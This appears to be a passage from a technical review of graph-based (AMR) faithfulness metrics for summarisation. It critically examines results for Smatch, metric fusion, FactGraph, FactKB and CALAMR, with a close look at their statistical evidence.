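With five source sentences, Smatch correlates better with human judgements on CNN/DM than ROUGE-L and BERTScore do. But its correlation of .17 accounts for only about 3% of the variation in those judgements, and QAGS and FactCC do twice as well. The lead over BERTScore could easily be chance, because even with 1,000 summaries a correlation this small has a standard error of about .03, and the test set contains only part of FRANK.

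On XSum, Smatch with five source sentences is not distinguishable from zero (p = .17), and it trails ROUGE-L and BERTScore by .12 and .14. This result is more damaging than the one on CNN/DM because XSum summaries are heavily reworded, while CNN/DM summaries copy much of their wording from the article. If the main advantage of AMR is that it ignores wording, it should have helped most on XSum.

One likely reason is that an XSum summary condenses a whole article into one sentence. The systems learned from summaries that were originally the article's opening sentence, which the dataset's makers removed from the source. Often no single remaining sentence contains everything in the summary, so comparing graphs one sentence at a time fails. The effect of adding source sentences fits this explanation. On CNN/DM, adding more makes the program more likely to find the right sentence, and the correlation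 rises. On XSum there may be no right sentence, so adding more mostly produces accidental matches. Synonyms probably contribute too, since AMR does not merge them.

The choice of comparison text may matter as much as the choice between graphs and words. If the ROUGE-L scores here use the reference summary, as is usual, they should be compared with the Smatch score against that summary, which is lower than ROUGE-L on both datasets. That version of Smatch also does better on XSum than on CNN/DM, as ROUGE-L and BERTScore do, while QAGS, FactCC and Smatch with five source sentences all do much worse on XSum. Smatch's lead on CNN/DM might therefore come from comparing summaries with the source, and have little to do with graphs.

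Smatch was also at a disadvantage because the baseline used the symmetric F-score, and precision would probably have done better. But on the entailment pairs in AMR4NLI, switching to precision raised the AUC of both Smatch and BERTScore by 6.0 points, so the same switch here might not have changed their order.

Ribeiro and colleagues describe the Smatch correlations as "small but consistent" and suggest that AMR may be an alternative way to verify content. The correlations are small, but the XSum figures make "consistent" hard to defend. The review by Malin and colleagues lists "graph" as the best metric in the Ribeiro study on both datasets. Readers could take this to mean Smatch, but it refers to FactGraph.

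### Answers and dialogue summaries

The same reviewers later ran their own comparison in *Faithfulness metric fusion* (Malin, Kalganova and Boulgouris, 2025). They had Llama 3.1, a small language model with 8 billion parameters, answer general-knowledge questions, answer questions about conversations, and summarise chat dialogues. People rated 100 items in each domain from 1 to 5. For the dialogue summaries, they rated each point separately, and the researchers averaged the ratings.

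The researchers also used a language model as a judge. One version rated faithfulness on a scale, and another gave a yes-or-no answer, which a program then adjusted according to the probability the model assigned to it. The table shows correlations with the human ratings, using the best judge and the best form of ROUGE for each task.

| Metric | Short answers | Long answers | Questions about conversations | Dialogue summaries |
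|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language model judge | .815 | .659 | .427 | .578 |
| ROUGE | .629 | .277 | .403 | .148 |
| BERTScore | .502 | .378 | .272 | .221 |
| Smatch | .183 | .228 | .192 | .150 |
| Smatch, ignoring role labels | .203 | .245 | .199 | .164 |

Smatch is far below the judge on every task. It roughly ties with ROUGE on dialogue summaries, and otherwise ROUGE and BERTScore both beat it. Ignoring the role labels slightly improved the correlation on all four tasks. The differences are tiny, but the labels distinguish the doer from the thing acted on, so removing them should have lowered the correlation if the graphs were catching errors that confuse the two.

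A score that compared only named entities did even worse, with correlations between −.13 and −.06 on the general-knowledge questions, depending on the version, and .07 on the questions about conversations. This is surprising, since answers are often wrong because they give the wrong name. Short answers are often fragments, such as a list of performers, and a parser trained mostly on full sentences may handle them badly.

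Only the last column, for the dialogue summaries, is about support. The question columns measure agreement with a reference answer, even when the model had a conversation to read, because the program compared the graph of each answer with the graph of a reference answer, and the raters also treated the reference answer as correct. For the dialogue summaries, the Smatch figure compares the summary with the full transcript, but it is still an F-score, not precision.

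With 100 ratings, a correlation must exceed about .20 to differ significantly from zero at the 5% level. The Smatch correlation for dialogue summaries does not, and its difference from the BERTScore correlation means little. Its difference from the correlation for the Llama 3.1 8B judge is large enough to take seriously, and would probably be larger with a current model because Llama 3.1 8B is a weak judge by 2026 standards.

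### A large weight and a tiny gain

Malin and colleagues then combined the metrics into one using an Explainable Boosting Machine, a model that learns a separate curve for each input and adds up the results. Users can also see how much each input contributes to the model's predictions. For dialogue summaries, graph scores had the largest total weight.

| Task | Weight of graph scores | Weight of the judge | Best single metric | Fused metric |
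|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short answers | .307 | .171 | .815 | .820 |
| Long answers | .370 | .194 | .659 | .795 |
| Questions about conversations | .244 | .148 | .461 | .507 |
| Dialogue summaries | .434 | .263 | .578 | .581 |

The best single metric for questions about conversations was a check of whether the response contained the reference answer, which narrowly beat the judge.

The researchers conclude that graph metrics are very important within the fused metric, despite their weak correlations on their own, but the weights are poor evidence for this. A weight shows how much the model uses an input, and a model can easily use an input heavily without predicting any better when there are many inputs and few ratings. If a dozen unrelated scores were pure noise, the strongest correlation between any of them and 80 human ratings would typically be around .2, positive or negative. The model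 would learn to use that score, which would be useless on new summaries. The graph category is especially prone to this because it contains many scores: Smatch, its variants without role labels or sense numbers, and the entity score, in several combinations of mean, maximum and minimum.

Predicting ratings that the model has not seen is a better test of the fused metric. On dialogue summaries, where graphs have their largest weight, fusion raises the correlation by only .003, from .578. Even with all 100 ratings, a correlation near .58 has a standard error of about .07, and the fused figure comes from a smaller held-out set. The .578 matches the judge's figure in the main comparison, so it apparently covers all the rated summaries and is not strictly comparable with the fused figure.

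Fusing metrics helps most on long answers, where it gains .136 over the best single metric. But the fused metric combines graphs with ROUGE, BERTScore and answer matching, so showing that the graphs contribute to the gain would require a comparison with a fused metric that leaves them out.

### Cutting a summary into facts

In the same study, having the judge rate summaries point by point had a much larger effect than any graph score. The correlation was .465 when the judge rated each point of a dialogue summary on a scale and a program averaged the ratings, compared with .164 when it rated the whole summary at once. The human raters had also worked point by point, which favours the first method, but checking small claims separately is sensible anyway. AMR could help with this because a graph offers natural places to divide a sentence.

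Nawrath, Nowak and colleagues (2024), in *On the Role of Summary Content Units in Text Summarization Evaluation*, tested this to measure how much of a reference summary's content a machine's summary covers, rather than whether the machine's summary is faithful. Their program parses each sentence of the reference summary into a graph and cuts out one piece for each core role (such as ARG0 or ARG1) of each predicate. A language model turns each piece back into a short sentence, and an entailment model checks which of these sentences follow from the machine's summary.

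They compared these units with ones that people wrote, ones that GPT-4 wrote, and ones built from semantic role triples, a simpler analysis of who did what. Of the two crudest methods, one used whole sentences as units and the other used random sequences of three to five words. The table shows Pearson correlations with human scores for individual summaries. The reference summaries in PyrXSum are very short, and those in TAC09 are long.

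| Units | RealSumm | PyrXSum | TAC09 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written by people | .59 | .70 | .76 |
| Written by GPT-4 | .54 | .58 | .71 |
| Semantic role triples | .51 | .46 | .73 |
| Cut from AMR graphs | .50 | .46 | .70 |
| Whole sentences | .48 | .37 | .73 |
| Random word sequences | .36 | .38 | .65 |

AMR units clearly beat whole sentences only on the very short summaries, and they never beat the simpler role triples. GPT-4 does much better than AMR units on those short summaries.

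The AMR units also introduced unsupported content. Some of the researchers rated the units and found significantly more hallucination in those cut from AMR graphs than in those built from role triples. Nawrath and colleagues suggest that cutting the graph may have destroyed information, or that the AMR models may have hallucinated. In their example of cutting, the program turned "Godfrey Elfwick recruited via Twitter to appear on World Have Your Say" into "Godfrey Elfwick will appear on World Have Your Say", but someone can be recruited to appear and then not turn up. Turning "The boy wants to go" into "The boy went" is the same kind of error. The researchers consider their cutting rules too naive and expect learned ones to do better.

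### Nearly equivalent sentences

The comparison with embeddings that most favours Smatch comes from research on translation. *Measuring Fine-Grained Semantic Equivalence with Abstract Meaning Representation* (Wein, Wang and Schneider, 2022) tests Smatch as a way to find sentence pairs that mean exactly the same thing. The study used 301 Spanish-English pairs from news, which people had rated for similarity from 0 to 5. A program translated each Spanish sentence into English, parsed both sentences and computed Smatch. The study compared Smatch with multilingual BERTScore, which compares word vectors across languages.

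| Measure | AMR similarity | Multilingual BERTScore |
|---|---|---|
| Correlation with ratings, all 301 pairs | .837 | .861 |
| Correlation, the metric's own top 20 pairs | .407 | −.002 |
| Correlation, pairs scoring above 0.8 | .268 | .165 |
| Average rating, pairs scoring above 0.8 | 4.98 | 4.89 |
| Average rating, pairs scoring above 0.7 | 4.86 | 3.80 |

Both overall correlations are far higher than any in the summary tests. Here the human ratings cover the whole range from unrelated to identical, so a metric can do well just by detecting when two sentences are on different topics. A summary is almost always on the same topic as its source, so the metric has to detect smaller differences.

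AMR similarity does slightly worse than BERTScore over all the pairs but better among the highest-scoring ones. This fits the AMR4NLI result, in which the very highest graph scores were the most reliable. The evidence is thin, though, because a correlation of .407 over 20 pairs is not significant at the 5% level, and the two top-20 lists may contain different pairs. The fixed cut-offs are not comparable either. BERTScore values all lie between 0.57 and 0.87, while AMR values run from 0.11 to 0.98, so a cut-off of 0.7 is much more lenient for BERTScore. AMR similarity also relied on a translation program, so ordinary BERTScore on the translated sentences would have been a fairer comparison.

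Another part of the study shows that a detector this strict would flag sentences that people judge equivalent. The researchers drew graphs by hand for 100 pairs of French and English sentences, which other annotators had already compared. Those annotators had found no difference in meaning in 43 pairs, but the graphs differed in 26 of them. In one pair, the English sentence has "all other religious buildings" and the French only "all other buildings", although both go on to describe the buildings as mosques or Koranic schools. In another, a single reached number one in Thailand "within a few weeks" of its release according to the English sentence, and in the first week according to the French.

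Wein and colleagues were right to want a metric that finds these differences. But a detector that flagged every mismatch would reject 60% of the pairs that readers considered equivalent. Parser mistakes can't explain these mismatches, because people drew the graphs. Some of the mismatches are also harmless when the source is more specific than the summary. For example, a source that says "in the first week" supports a summary that says "within a few weeks".

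### Ignoring harmless changes and catching harmful ones

The sentence pairs of Zeidler and colleagues help explain why graphs look good in some tests and poor in others. The table shows the percentage of comparisons in which each metric ranked two SICK pairs in the same order as people did. BLEU, a translation metric, represents word overlap here.

| Sentence pairs ranked | BLEU | BERTScore | Smatch |
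|---|---|---|---|
| All kinds together | 42.4 | 47.0 | 57.9 |
| Negation only | 43.3 | 47.3 | 40.8 |
| Opposites only | 49.2 | 48.3 | 48.5 |
| Omitted or added phrases only | 45.9 | 52.3 | 45.6 |
| Swapped roles only | 46.9 | 40.6 | 40.6 |

Smatch has a clear lead when all kinds of difference are mixed together, but not within any of the four kinds of error, such as negations or additions. The overall lead probably comes from harmless changes, such as a switch to the passive or from "a" to "the", which Smatch ignores much as people do. Passives average only 0.11 on BLEU, and BERTScore also gives them lower scores, so both metrics rank many faithful rewordings below real errors.

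Of these, added phrases are the closest to unsupported content, and BERTScore ranks them best. It also did well on this kind of error in FRANK. Ribeiro and colleagues found that its correlation with human judgements in FRANK depended strongly on errors where the source has nothing to check the summary against.

In these studies, graph overlap is better at recognising that two sentences have the same meaning than at judging how wrong a sentence is. It can correctly accept a passive paraphrase that word overlap would flag. But an invented detail usually adds new words as well as new triples, so word overlap and embeddings can also detect it, without the risk of parsing errors.

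Aligned graphs may contain useful information that a simple average doesn't show. In *Graph Alignment Topology as an Inductive Bias for Grounding Detection*, Landes, Herur and colleagues (2026) found that the average distance between aligned nodes was about the same for supported and hallucinated answers. The two groups separated only inside a trained network.

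## FactGraph: a classifier that reads text and graphs

Smatch treats every triple alike, but a trained classifier can learn from human judgements which differences between a source and a summary matter. Ribeiro and colleagues built one such classifier, FactGraph, in 2022. It uses both the plain text and AMR graphs to predict whether the source supports a single summary sentence.

### Preparing the graphs

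Like the Smatch baseline, FactGraph first selects the source sentences whose embeddings are closest to that of the summary sentence. It selects five, and SPRING parses each of them and the summary sentence into a graph. The part of FactGraph that reads text still receives the whole document, including the sentences that weren't selected.

A language model has vectors for words and pieces of words, but not for labelled edges. FactGraph therefore turns each role into a node of its own. The ARG0 edge from want-01 to boy becomes two unlabelled edges, one from want-01 to a new ARG0 node and one from that node to boy. "The boy wants to go" now has six nodes and six edges:

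```
want-01 → ARG0 → boy
want-01 → ARG1 → go-01
go-01   → ARG0 → boy
```

The two ARG0 nodes are separate, but there is still only one boy.

Language models split rare words into pieces. If the model splits "centrifuge" into "centri" and "fuge", each piece becomes a node with all the edges of the original node.

### Two encoders from one language model

The text encoder and the graph encoder both use ELECTRA, an English language model with 110 million parameters that was trained to spot words another program had replaced. Ribeiro and colleagues left ELECTRA's own parameters unchanged and trained only adapters, small networks inside each layer that add about 1.4% to the parameter count.

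The text encoder takes the summary and the document together. Within a layer, each word piece i has a vector hᵢ, which the adapter adjusts:

```
zᵢ = W_o σ( W_p LN(hᵢ) ) + hᵢ
```

LN puts the vector on a standard scale. The matrix W_p compresses it to 32 numbers, σ applies a simple non-linear function, and W_o expands the result to the vector's original length. The adapter then adds hᵢ, so it only has to learn a correction to ELECTRA's vector. After the last layer, the vector of a special marker at the start of the text represents the whole text.

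The graph encoder needs an adapter that takes account of the edges. Ribeiro, Zhang and Gurevych (2021), in *Structural Adapters in Pretrained Language Models for AMR-to-Text Generation*, had designed one for the task of turning AMR graphs into sentences. For each node v, it computes:

```
g_v = the sum, over both edge directions r, of
      W_r × (the average of LN(h_u) over all neighbours u of v in direction r)

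z_v = W_e σ(g_v) + h_v
```

To update a node v, the adapter averages the vectors of the nodes with edges into v and multiplies the average by a learned matrix. It does the same for the nodes that v's edges lead to, using a second learned matrix. It then adds the two results, applies σ, expands the result with W_e and adds v's old vector.

In the graph of "The boy wants to go", the neighbours of go-01 are two role nodes. Its vector reflects both roles after one layer, and also want-01 and boy, which are two steps away, after two. In the graph of "The boy went", go-01 has no want-01 nearby, so it gets a different vector. Smatch precision does not capture this difference, but a classifier could learn to use it.

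ELECTRA's attention mechanism also lets nodes exchange information, but it treats them all as connected. The adapter adds the graph's actual connections. These clearly help in generating text from AMR, where the graph is the only input. On one AMR collection, a language model scored 38.7 BLEU with ordinary adapters and 44.0 with structural adapters in its encoder. The connections may help less in a checker that also has the text.

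### From six graphs to a verdict

FactGraph averages the node vectors of each graph, which leaves one vector for the summary, z_s, and one for each source sentence, z₁ to z₅. An attention layer compares the summary's vector with each of the others and gives each source graph a weight:

```
αᵢ = Attn(z_s, zᵢ)
g  = the sum of αᵢ × W_r × zᵢ over the five source graphs
```

The classifier receives the text vector and g side by side, and outputs a probability that the summary is faithful.

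Unlike Smatch, which pairs the nodes of the two graphs, FactGraph reduces each graph to a single vector before comparing them. Details of who did what to whom can get lost in this averaging. In the published formula, the summary's graph affects g only through the weights. The text encoder, by contrast, can compare individual words of the summary and the document in every layer. Landes and colleagues later built a detector that links the nodes of the two graphs directly.

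### Training data

Ribeiro and colleagues combined four collections of human judgements into one dataset, FactCollect. They took 953 items from the QAGS paper, 1,434 from the FactCC paper, 2,500 from Maynez and colleagues and 4,942 from FRANK. Removing duplicates left 9,567 items, with 8,667 for training, 300 for development and 600 for testing. All the summaries are of news articles from CNN/DM or XSum.

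The best version of FactGraph was also pretrained. Its structural adapters learned to predict hidden nodes in 55,635 hand-made AMR graphs. Its text adapters learned to recognise errors that a rule-based program had introduced into sentences from source documents.

The CNN/DM and XSum parts of FactCollect differ greatly in the share of their summaries that are faithful. The accuracy figures that Ribeiro and colleagues published with their code imply that about 301 of the 370 CNN/DM items in the test set are faithful, but only about 21 of the 230 XSum items. A program that ignored the content and called every CNN/DM summary faithful and every XSum summary unfaithful would therefore pass 301 of the 322 faithful items and flag 209 of the 278 unfaithful ones, for a balanced accuracy of 84%.

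### Results on the test set

The main comparison system is FactCC+, which is FactCC retrained on FactCollect. QUALS, like QAGS, works by generating and answering questions. The table gives balanced accuracy, averaged over five training runs for FactCC+ and FactGraph.

| System | All | CNN/DM | XSum |
|---|---|---|---|
| QAGS | 79.8 | 64.2 | 59.3 |
| QUALS | 78.3 | 60.8 | 57.5 |
| FactCC | 76.0 | 69.0 | 55.9 |
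| FactCC+ | 83.9 | 68.0 | 58.3 |
| FactGraph, no preliminary training | 86.3 | 73.0 | 68.6 |
| FactGraph, structural adapters pretrained | 86.4 | 74.1 | 70.4 |
| FactGraph, both kinds of adapter pretrained | 87.6 | 76.0 | 69.9 |

These were strong results in 2022, and Ribeiro and colleagues report that the overall lead over FactCC+ is statistically significant. But the overall scores overstate how well every system checks content. FactCC+ scores about the same as guessing from the dataset alone, and FactGraph scores less than four points above that. FactGraph's overall score is also far higher than its score on either dataset, which is possible only because telling the datasets apart raises the overall score so much. The separate scores for CNN/DM and XSum are a better measure of how well the systems check content.

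FactGraph's largest lead over FactCC+, 69.9 against 58.3 in balanced accuracy on XSum, comes mostly from about five summaries. Only 21 of the XSum summaries are faithful, so each of these is worth 2.4 points. The balanced accuracy and F1 scores together imply that FactGraph passed about ten of the 21 and FactCC+ about five. Both flagged more than 90% of the unfaithful summaries, but FactGraph still rejected about half of the faithful ones.

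FactGraph also correlated better than FactCC+ with human judgements on FRANK. The correlations were .45 against .40 on CNN/DM and .30 against .24 on XSum. For this test, Ribeiro and colleagues trained both systems without the FRANK data. The gains are smaller, but they were measured on many more summaries. Both systems did far better than untrained Smatch.

These results don't isolate the effect of the graphs. FactCC and FactGraph also use different language models and training methods, so FactGraph might have outperformed FactCC even without graphs.

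### What the graphs contribute

Ribeiro and colleagues removed parts of FactGraph and measured balanced accuracy on the 300 development items. They also replaced AMR with two simpler kinds of graph. One is a dependency graph, which links the words of a sentence by grammatical relations such as subject and object. The other is built from short statements that OpenIE extracts from a sentence, staying close to its wording.

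| Input to the classifier | Balanced accuracy | Fewer errors than text alone, out of 300 |
|---|---|---|
| AMR graphs only | 77.7 | – |
| Text only | 88.4 | – |
| Text and dependency graphs | 90.2 | about 5 |
| Text and OpenIE graphs | 90.5 | about 6 |
| Text and AMR graphs | 91.2 | about 8 |

The classifier performs almost as well with text alone. With graphs alone, it scores more than ten points lower, which is worse than guessing each label from the example's dataset if the development set has the same mix as the test set. Ribeiro and colleagues point out that the text encoder receives the full document, while the graph encoder receives only five sentences, without verb tenses.

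Adding AMR graphs to the text improves the result by 2.8 points, or about eight summaries. This gain could be due to chance, depending on how many errors the graphs corrected and how many they introduced, which the paper does not report. Chance is an unlikely explanation if they corrected eight errors and introduced none, but if they corrected 14 and introduced six, a gap this large would arise by chance about one time in nine.

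The gain from AMR itself is even smaller. Dependency graphs, which are much easier to produce, already account for about five of the eight summaries gained. The remaining three are too few to show that representing meaning works better than representing grammar.

The number of source graphs matters about as much as the type of graph. Balanced accuracy on the development set was 90.1 with one source graph, 90.9 with three, 91.2 with five and 89.8 with seven. The 91.2 is probably slightly too high, because it is the best of these four scores and the researchers also used the development set to choose the best stage of training.

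With one source graph, the score is 1.7 points above text alone, which is odd. Attention weights normally add up to 1, so a single source graph would always get a weight of 1, and by the published formula the summary's graph would then have no effect. Either the program does something the formula leaves out, or part of the gain doesn't come from comparing graphs. For example, the graph encoder might help by directing the classifier to the most relevant source sentence. Giving the second encoder the same five sentences as plain text would have tested this, but the paper has no such control.

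### Marking single relations

Ribeiro and colleagues built a second version, FactGraph-E, which judges each edge of the summary's graph separately, because an editor can't tell what to fix from a verdict on a whole sentence.

It joins the summary's graph to each of the five source graphs in turn and runs the graph encoder on each pair. A node of the summary's graph therefore gets five vectors, which the program adds up. An alignment tool also finds the summary words that the node stands for, and the program adds up their vectors from the text encoder. It then joins the two sums, and describes each edge by the vectors of the nodes at its ends:

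```
node v      = [ sum of the text vectors of v's words ; sum of v's five graph vectors ]
edge (u, v) = [ node u ; node v ]
```

A classifier labels each edge as supported or unsupported. If any edge is unsupported, so is the summary.

The training labels come from the XSum summaries in which Maynez and colleagues' annotators had marked unsupported words. An edge counts as unsupported if the node at either end stands for a marked word. This rule is rough: if a summary gives the wrong first name to a man who did resign, the edge between the name and the man is correctly labeled unsupported, but so is every other edge that touches the name.

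The paper's example is an article about Margaret Fleming, a missing 36-year-old last seen at her home in Inverkip on 28 October. According to the summary, the police are appealing for help to find a woman who disappeared six years ago, a duration the article never mentions. In the summary's graph, a relation connects the node for being missing to a quantity with the value 6 and the unit year. FactGraph-E marks this relation as unsupported.

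The appeal for help is harder to check because the article words it differently, saying that a detective was keen to speak to anyone who remembered Fleming from college or might have been in touch with her since. FactGraph-E correctly labels as supported the claim that police appealed for help in tracing her.

Ribeiro and colleagues compared FactGraph with DAE (dependency arc entailment), which also flags the six years but wrongly rejects the appeal. Goyal and Durrett (2021), in *Annotating and Modeling Fine-grained Factuality in Summarization*, trained this version of DAE on the same XSum annotations. DAE classifies each grammatical link in the summary independently, using only the two linked words' vectors. In one of their examples, the link between "seven" and "games" is supported, but the one between "arrested" and "games" is not, because the games were not arrested.

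One example can't show which system locates errors better, and the paper's systematic comparison covers only the verdicts on whole summaries. The table shows balanced accuracy on the 500 XSum summaries that Goyal and Durrett had set aside for testing.

| System | Trained on verdicts for whole summaries | Trained on labels for single relations |
|---|---|---|
| Text only | 65.6 | 78.7 (DAE) |
| Text and AMR graphs | 74.9 | 81.1 (FactGraph-E) |

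Adding graphs appears to help by 9.3 points in the first column but by only 2.4 in the second. Detailed labels improve the text-only system by 13.1 points. For anyone building a detector, paying annotators to mark the exact words that are wrong looks like a better investment than adding a parser.

FactGraph-E is also much less accurate on single edges than on whole summaries. The version that Ribeiro and colleagues released has a balanced accuracy of 84.5% on summaries and 65.9% on edges. Both figures are probably too high, because the researchers chose this version by its results on the test set. The two scores can differ so much because one flagged edge is enough for a summary to count as unsupported, so the detector can flag the wrong edge of an unfaithful summary and still classify the summary correctly.

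Producing the graphs also takes time. Preparing 1,000 XSum items took 136 seconds for DAE and 1,332 seconds for FactGraph-E, even with four graphics cards running the parser. A faster, older parser reduced FactGraph-E's preparation time to 428 seconds. Checking took 63 seconds for DAE and 75 to 79 seconds for FactGraph-E.

### Comparisons with later text-only detectors

FactGraph's lead lasted about a year. In *FactKB*, Feng, Balachandran and colleagues (2023) tested a text-only detector on the same FactCollect split. They started from RoBERTa, a language model about the same size as ELECTRA, and trained it to fill in missing words in sentences made from a database of facts. One such sentence places the University of Edinburgh in Scotland and leaves the continent blank. They then trained the model on FactCollect. The table gives ranges because they made three versions, each with a different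 kind of practice sentence.

| System | All | CNN/DM | XSum |
|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa | 76.1 | 62.5 | 62.1 |
| SummaC | 86.6 | 75.4 | 71.9 |
| FactGraph | 87.6 | 76.0 | 69.9 |
| FactKB | 89.1–89.4 | 77.3–78.3 | 76.4–77.3 |

FactKB needs no parser and beats FactGraph on both datasets. SummaC, which combines entailment scores for pairs of sentences, comes within about a point of FactGraph overall and is slightly ahead on XSum. The XSum comparison is again fragile, since FactKB's lead of about seven points amounts to classifying two or three more faithful summaries correctly.

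FRANK is a firmer basis for comparison, with 1,575 test summaries. The best version of FactKB has a Pearson correlation of .47 with human judgements, against .35 for FactGraph. FactGraph does better only in Spearman correlation on XSum, at .49 against .39. Feng and colleagues also found that FactKB was especially good at detecting errors about entities, events and the relations between them. AMR graphs represent all three, so FactGraph should have had the advantage on these errors.

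Feng and colleagues then tested the detectors, without further training, on three sets of medical and scientific claims paired with evidence. The table shows the detectors' balanced accuracy and includes one version of FactKB.

| System | CovidFact | HealthVer | SciFact |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random scores | 52.7 | 46.8 | 49.0 |
| RoBERTa | 59.0 | 55.0 | 58.1 |
| FactGraph | 57.6 | 55.1 | 61.0 |
| FactGraph-E | 50.6 | 50.6 | 56.7 |
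| FactKB | 64.8 | 60.1 | 62.9 |

On new subjects, FactGraph does about as well as plain RoBERTa, which it had beaten by more than 11 points on news. It lost this lead even though AMR represents a medical claim in the same way as a news report. FactGraph-E is close to guessing on two of the three sets. Goyal and Durrett had seen a similar failure in DAE, whose training on XSum did not carry over to CNN/DM, where their best model trained on XSum scored only 55.9%.

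Chan, Zeng and Ji (2023), in *Interpretable Automatic Fine-grained Inconsistency Detection in Text Summarization*, retrained several detectors, including FactGraph, to classify errors in summaries by type, such as an invented noun or a misused verb. FactGraph had a balanced accuracy of 59.6%, below the 63.6% of BERT, a plain language model. On summaries from the newest systems in the study, however, FactGraph was slightly ahead, at 63.6% against 62.5%. When each detector picked the five most relevant facts from a Wikipedia passage, FactGraph found 60% of the facts that bore on a claim, BERT found 53%, and Chan and colleagues' own system, which uses semantic roles instead of AMR, found 68%.

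In *PatentEval*, Zuo, Gerdes and colleagues (2024) used FactGraph to score machine-written patent abstracts. They compared its scores with expert judgments using Kendall's tau, a rank correlation for which 0 means no relation. FactGraph reached only .07, while QAFactEval, which generates and answers questions about the text, reached .25. Zuo and colleagues suspect that the parser could not handle the long, complex sentences in patents. However, the experts were choosing the better of two abstracts and could reject one for being wordy or incomplete, so the test is weak evidence of how well either metric measures faithfulness.

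Some later papers do not compare their methods with FactGraph, though the comparison would have been useful. *AMRFACT* (Qiu, Huang and colleagues, 2023) notes that FactGraph depends on human-labelled data and leaves the classifier out of its tests. *GraphCheck* (2025) compares GPT-4, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and several specialised detectors, but not FactGraph.

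## Aligning source and response graphs with network flow

FactGraph turns each graph into a single vector before comparing it with the others, so it can't show which part of the source supports a given word of the summary. CALAMR (Component ALignment for Abstract Meaning Representation) keeps both graphs whole and draws weighted links between their nodes. Landes and Di Eugenio (2024) built it to find which parts of a document a summary covers. Landes and other colleagues have since used the links to train a detector, CalamrFlow, and to generate hospital discharge summaries.

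### Linking the nodes

CALAMR builds one graph for the source and another for the summary. In each graph, a root node connects to a node for every sentence, and each sentence node connects to that sentence's AMR graph. The program links every concept in the summary to every concept in the source, gives each link a capacity between 0 and 1, and discards the weakest links. Unlike in Smatch, one node can keep several links.

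The capacity depends on how similar the two nodes' vectors are. The vectors come from SBERT. For a verb such as chase-01, CALAMR combines the vector of the word in its sentence with those of PropBank's description of the verb ("follow, pursue"), PropBank's descriptions of its roles (such as "follower") and the nodes that fill those roles. It also adds the vectors of nearby nodes, by default with full weight at one step and half weight at two. The capacity is then:

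```
c        = (cosine similarity of the two vectors)^μ
σ(c)     = 1 / (1 + e^(0.5 − c)) − 0.5
capacity = c + σ(c), limited to the range from 0 to 1
```

The user sets the exponent μ separately for each type of node, and a value above 1 penalises middling similarities. The σ term pushes values away from the middle, so a c of 0.9 gives a capacity of almost exactly 1, 0.5 gives 0.5, and 0.1 gives almost exactly 0. Finally, CALAMR lowers the capacity if the two nodes come from dissimilar sentences, so the link between "cat" nodes from two unrelated stories is weaker.

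The vectors are poor at recording who did what to whom. For each role of a verb, CALAMR adds the role's vector to the vector of whatever fills it, then sums the results. The order of addition makes no difference, so the total for chase-01 combines the same two roles and two animals in "The dog chased the cat" and "The cat chased the dog". Any difference between the totals has to come from the SBERT word vectors, which depend on context. Smatch, by contrast, would match neither role edge.

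### Maximum flow

A flow network is like a system of water pipes. Each pipe has a capacity, the most water it can carry, and whatever flows into a junction must flow out again. The maximum flow is the most water that can get from the inlet to the outlet. If a pipe of capacity 5 leads into a pipe of capacity 2, the maximum flow is 2. (Textbooks call the inlet the "source", but here that word already means the document.)

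In CALAMR's network, flow enters at the outermost nodes of the summary's graph. It can move towards the root along the role edges or cross a link into the source's graph, where it moves to the root and exits. The role edges have unlimited capacity, so only the links restrict the flow.

Suppose the source is "The dog slept" and the summary is "The dog slept in the garden". The summary's graph has three nodes, including one for the garden, which is not in the source. The capacities below are made up.

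| Summary node | Source node | Capacity | Flow |
|---|---|---|---|
| sleep-01 | sleep-01 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| dog | dog | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| garden | dog | 0.1 | 0.1 |

Flow enters at "dog" and "garden". From "dog", 0.8 crosses directly to the source's graph, and from "garden", 0.1 does. Another 0.9 goes up to sleep-01 and crosses there. The total of 1.8 is the maximum, because all the flow has to cross one of these three links and each is full.

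CALAMR next sets the capacity of low-flow links to zero and computes the flow again. With a cut-off of 0.3, "garden" loses its only link, and the total flow falls to 1.7. This invented node is now the only one in the summary with no counterpart in the source.

In this example, each link is filled to capacity, as in any first pass where the role edges are unlimited. The flow across a single link therefore adds nothing to the result of the similarity formula. The useful new information is the total flow through each branch of a graph. CALAMR divides this total by the number of nodes in the branch and removes all the branch's links if the average is too low.

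Landes and Di Eugenio illustrate this with a source in which Joe's dog was running in the garden and a summary in which the dog was chasing a cat there. The source's branch for running has two nodes, run-02 and garden. Only garden has a counterpart in the summary, with a flow of 0.63, so the branch's average flow is 0.32. A cut-off of 0.4 would remove the garden's link, although the garden is in both texts. Pruning by branch can therefore remove accidental matches between unrelated sentences, but it can also remove correct matches whose neighbouring nodes have no match.

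After pruning, CALAMR reverses the direction of flow to measure how much of the source the summary covers. It alternates between the two directions until the flows stop changing. In another of the paper's examples, the summary contains the sentence "A plane flew over", which is unrelated to the source, and all the nodes of that sentence end up with zero flow.

Re-entrancy can cause alignment to fail. In "The boy wants to go", flow from the boy can reach the root directly through want-01 or by way of go-01. Both paths have unlimited capacity, so the algorithm may send all the flow along one, and CALAMR may then prune links on the other. Landes and Di Eugenio call this "catastrophic alignment failure". They address it by limiting each incoming edge to an equal share of the flow. This repaired all the summary graphs and about 80% of the source graphs in their news collection, where a little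 over 2% of nodes were re-entrant.

### CALAMR's scores and how they were tested

The simplest scores count nodes. The summary aligned portion is the share of the summary's nodes that still have a link, and the source aligned portion is the same for the source. These resemble precision and recall, and CALAMR combines them as an F-score does. In the example of the sleeping dog, they are 2/3 and 2/2, for a combined score of 0.80. Another pair of scores measures the flow that reaches each root, and these can exceed 1 because a node with several good links contributes more than once.

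The summary aligned portion is the natural choice for a detector because it doesn't penalize a summary for leaving things out. But it counts aligned nodes without comparing the edges between them. Every node in the summary "The boy went" could align with the source "The boy did not go", and the summary's Smatch precision would also be perfect.

The main test used news reports from AMR 3.0, with hand-made graphs for both the articles and their summaries. Landes and Di Eugenio first aligned each article with its own summary. They then swapped the summaries of 33 pairs of articles and repeated the alignment.

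| Score | Own summary | Another article's summary |
|---|---|---|
| Summary aligned portion | 86.6% | 35.1% |
| Source aligned portion | 43.2% | 14.6% |
| Flow at the summary's root | 7.21 | 2.61 |
| Flow at the source's root | 0.67 | 0.20 |

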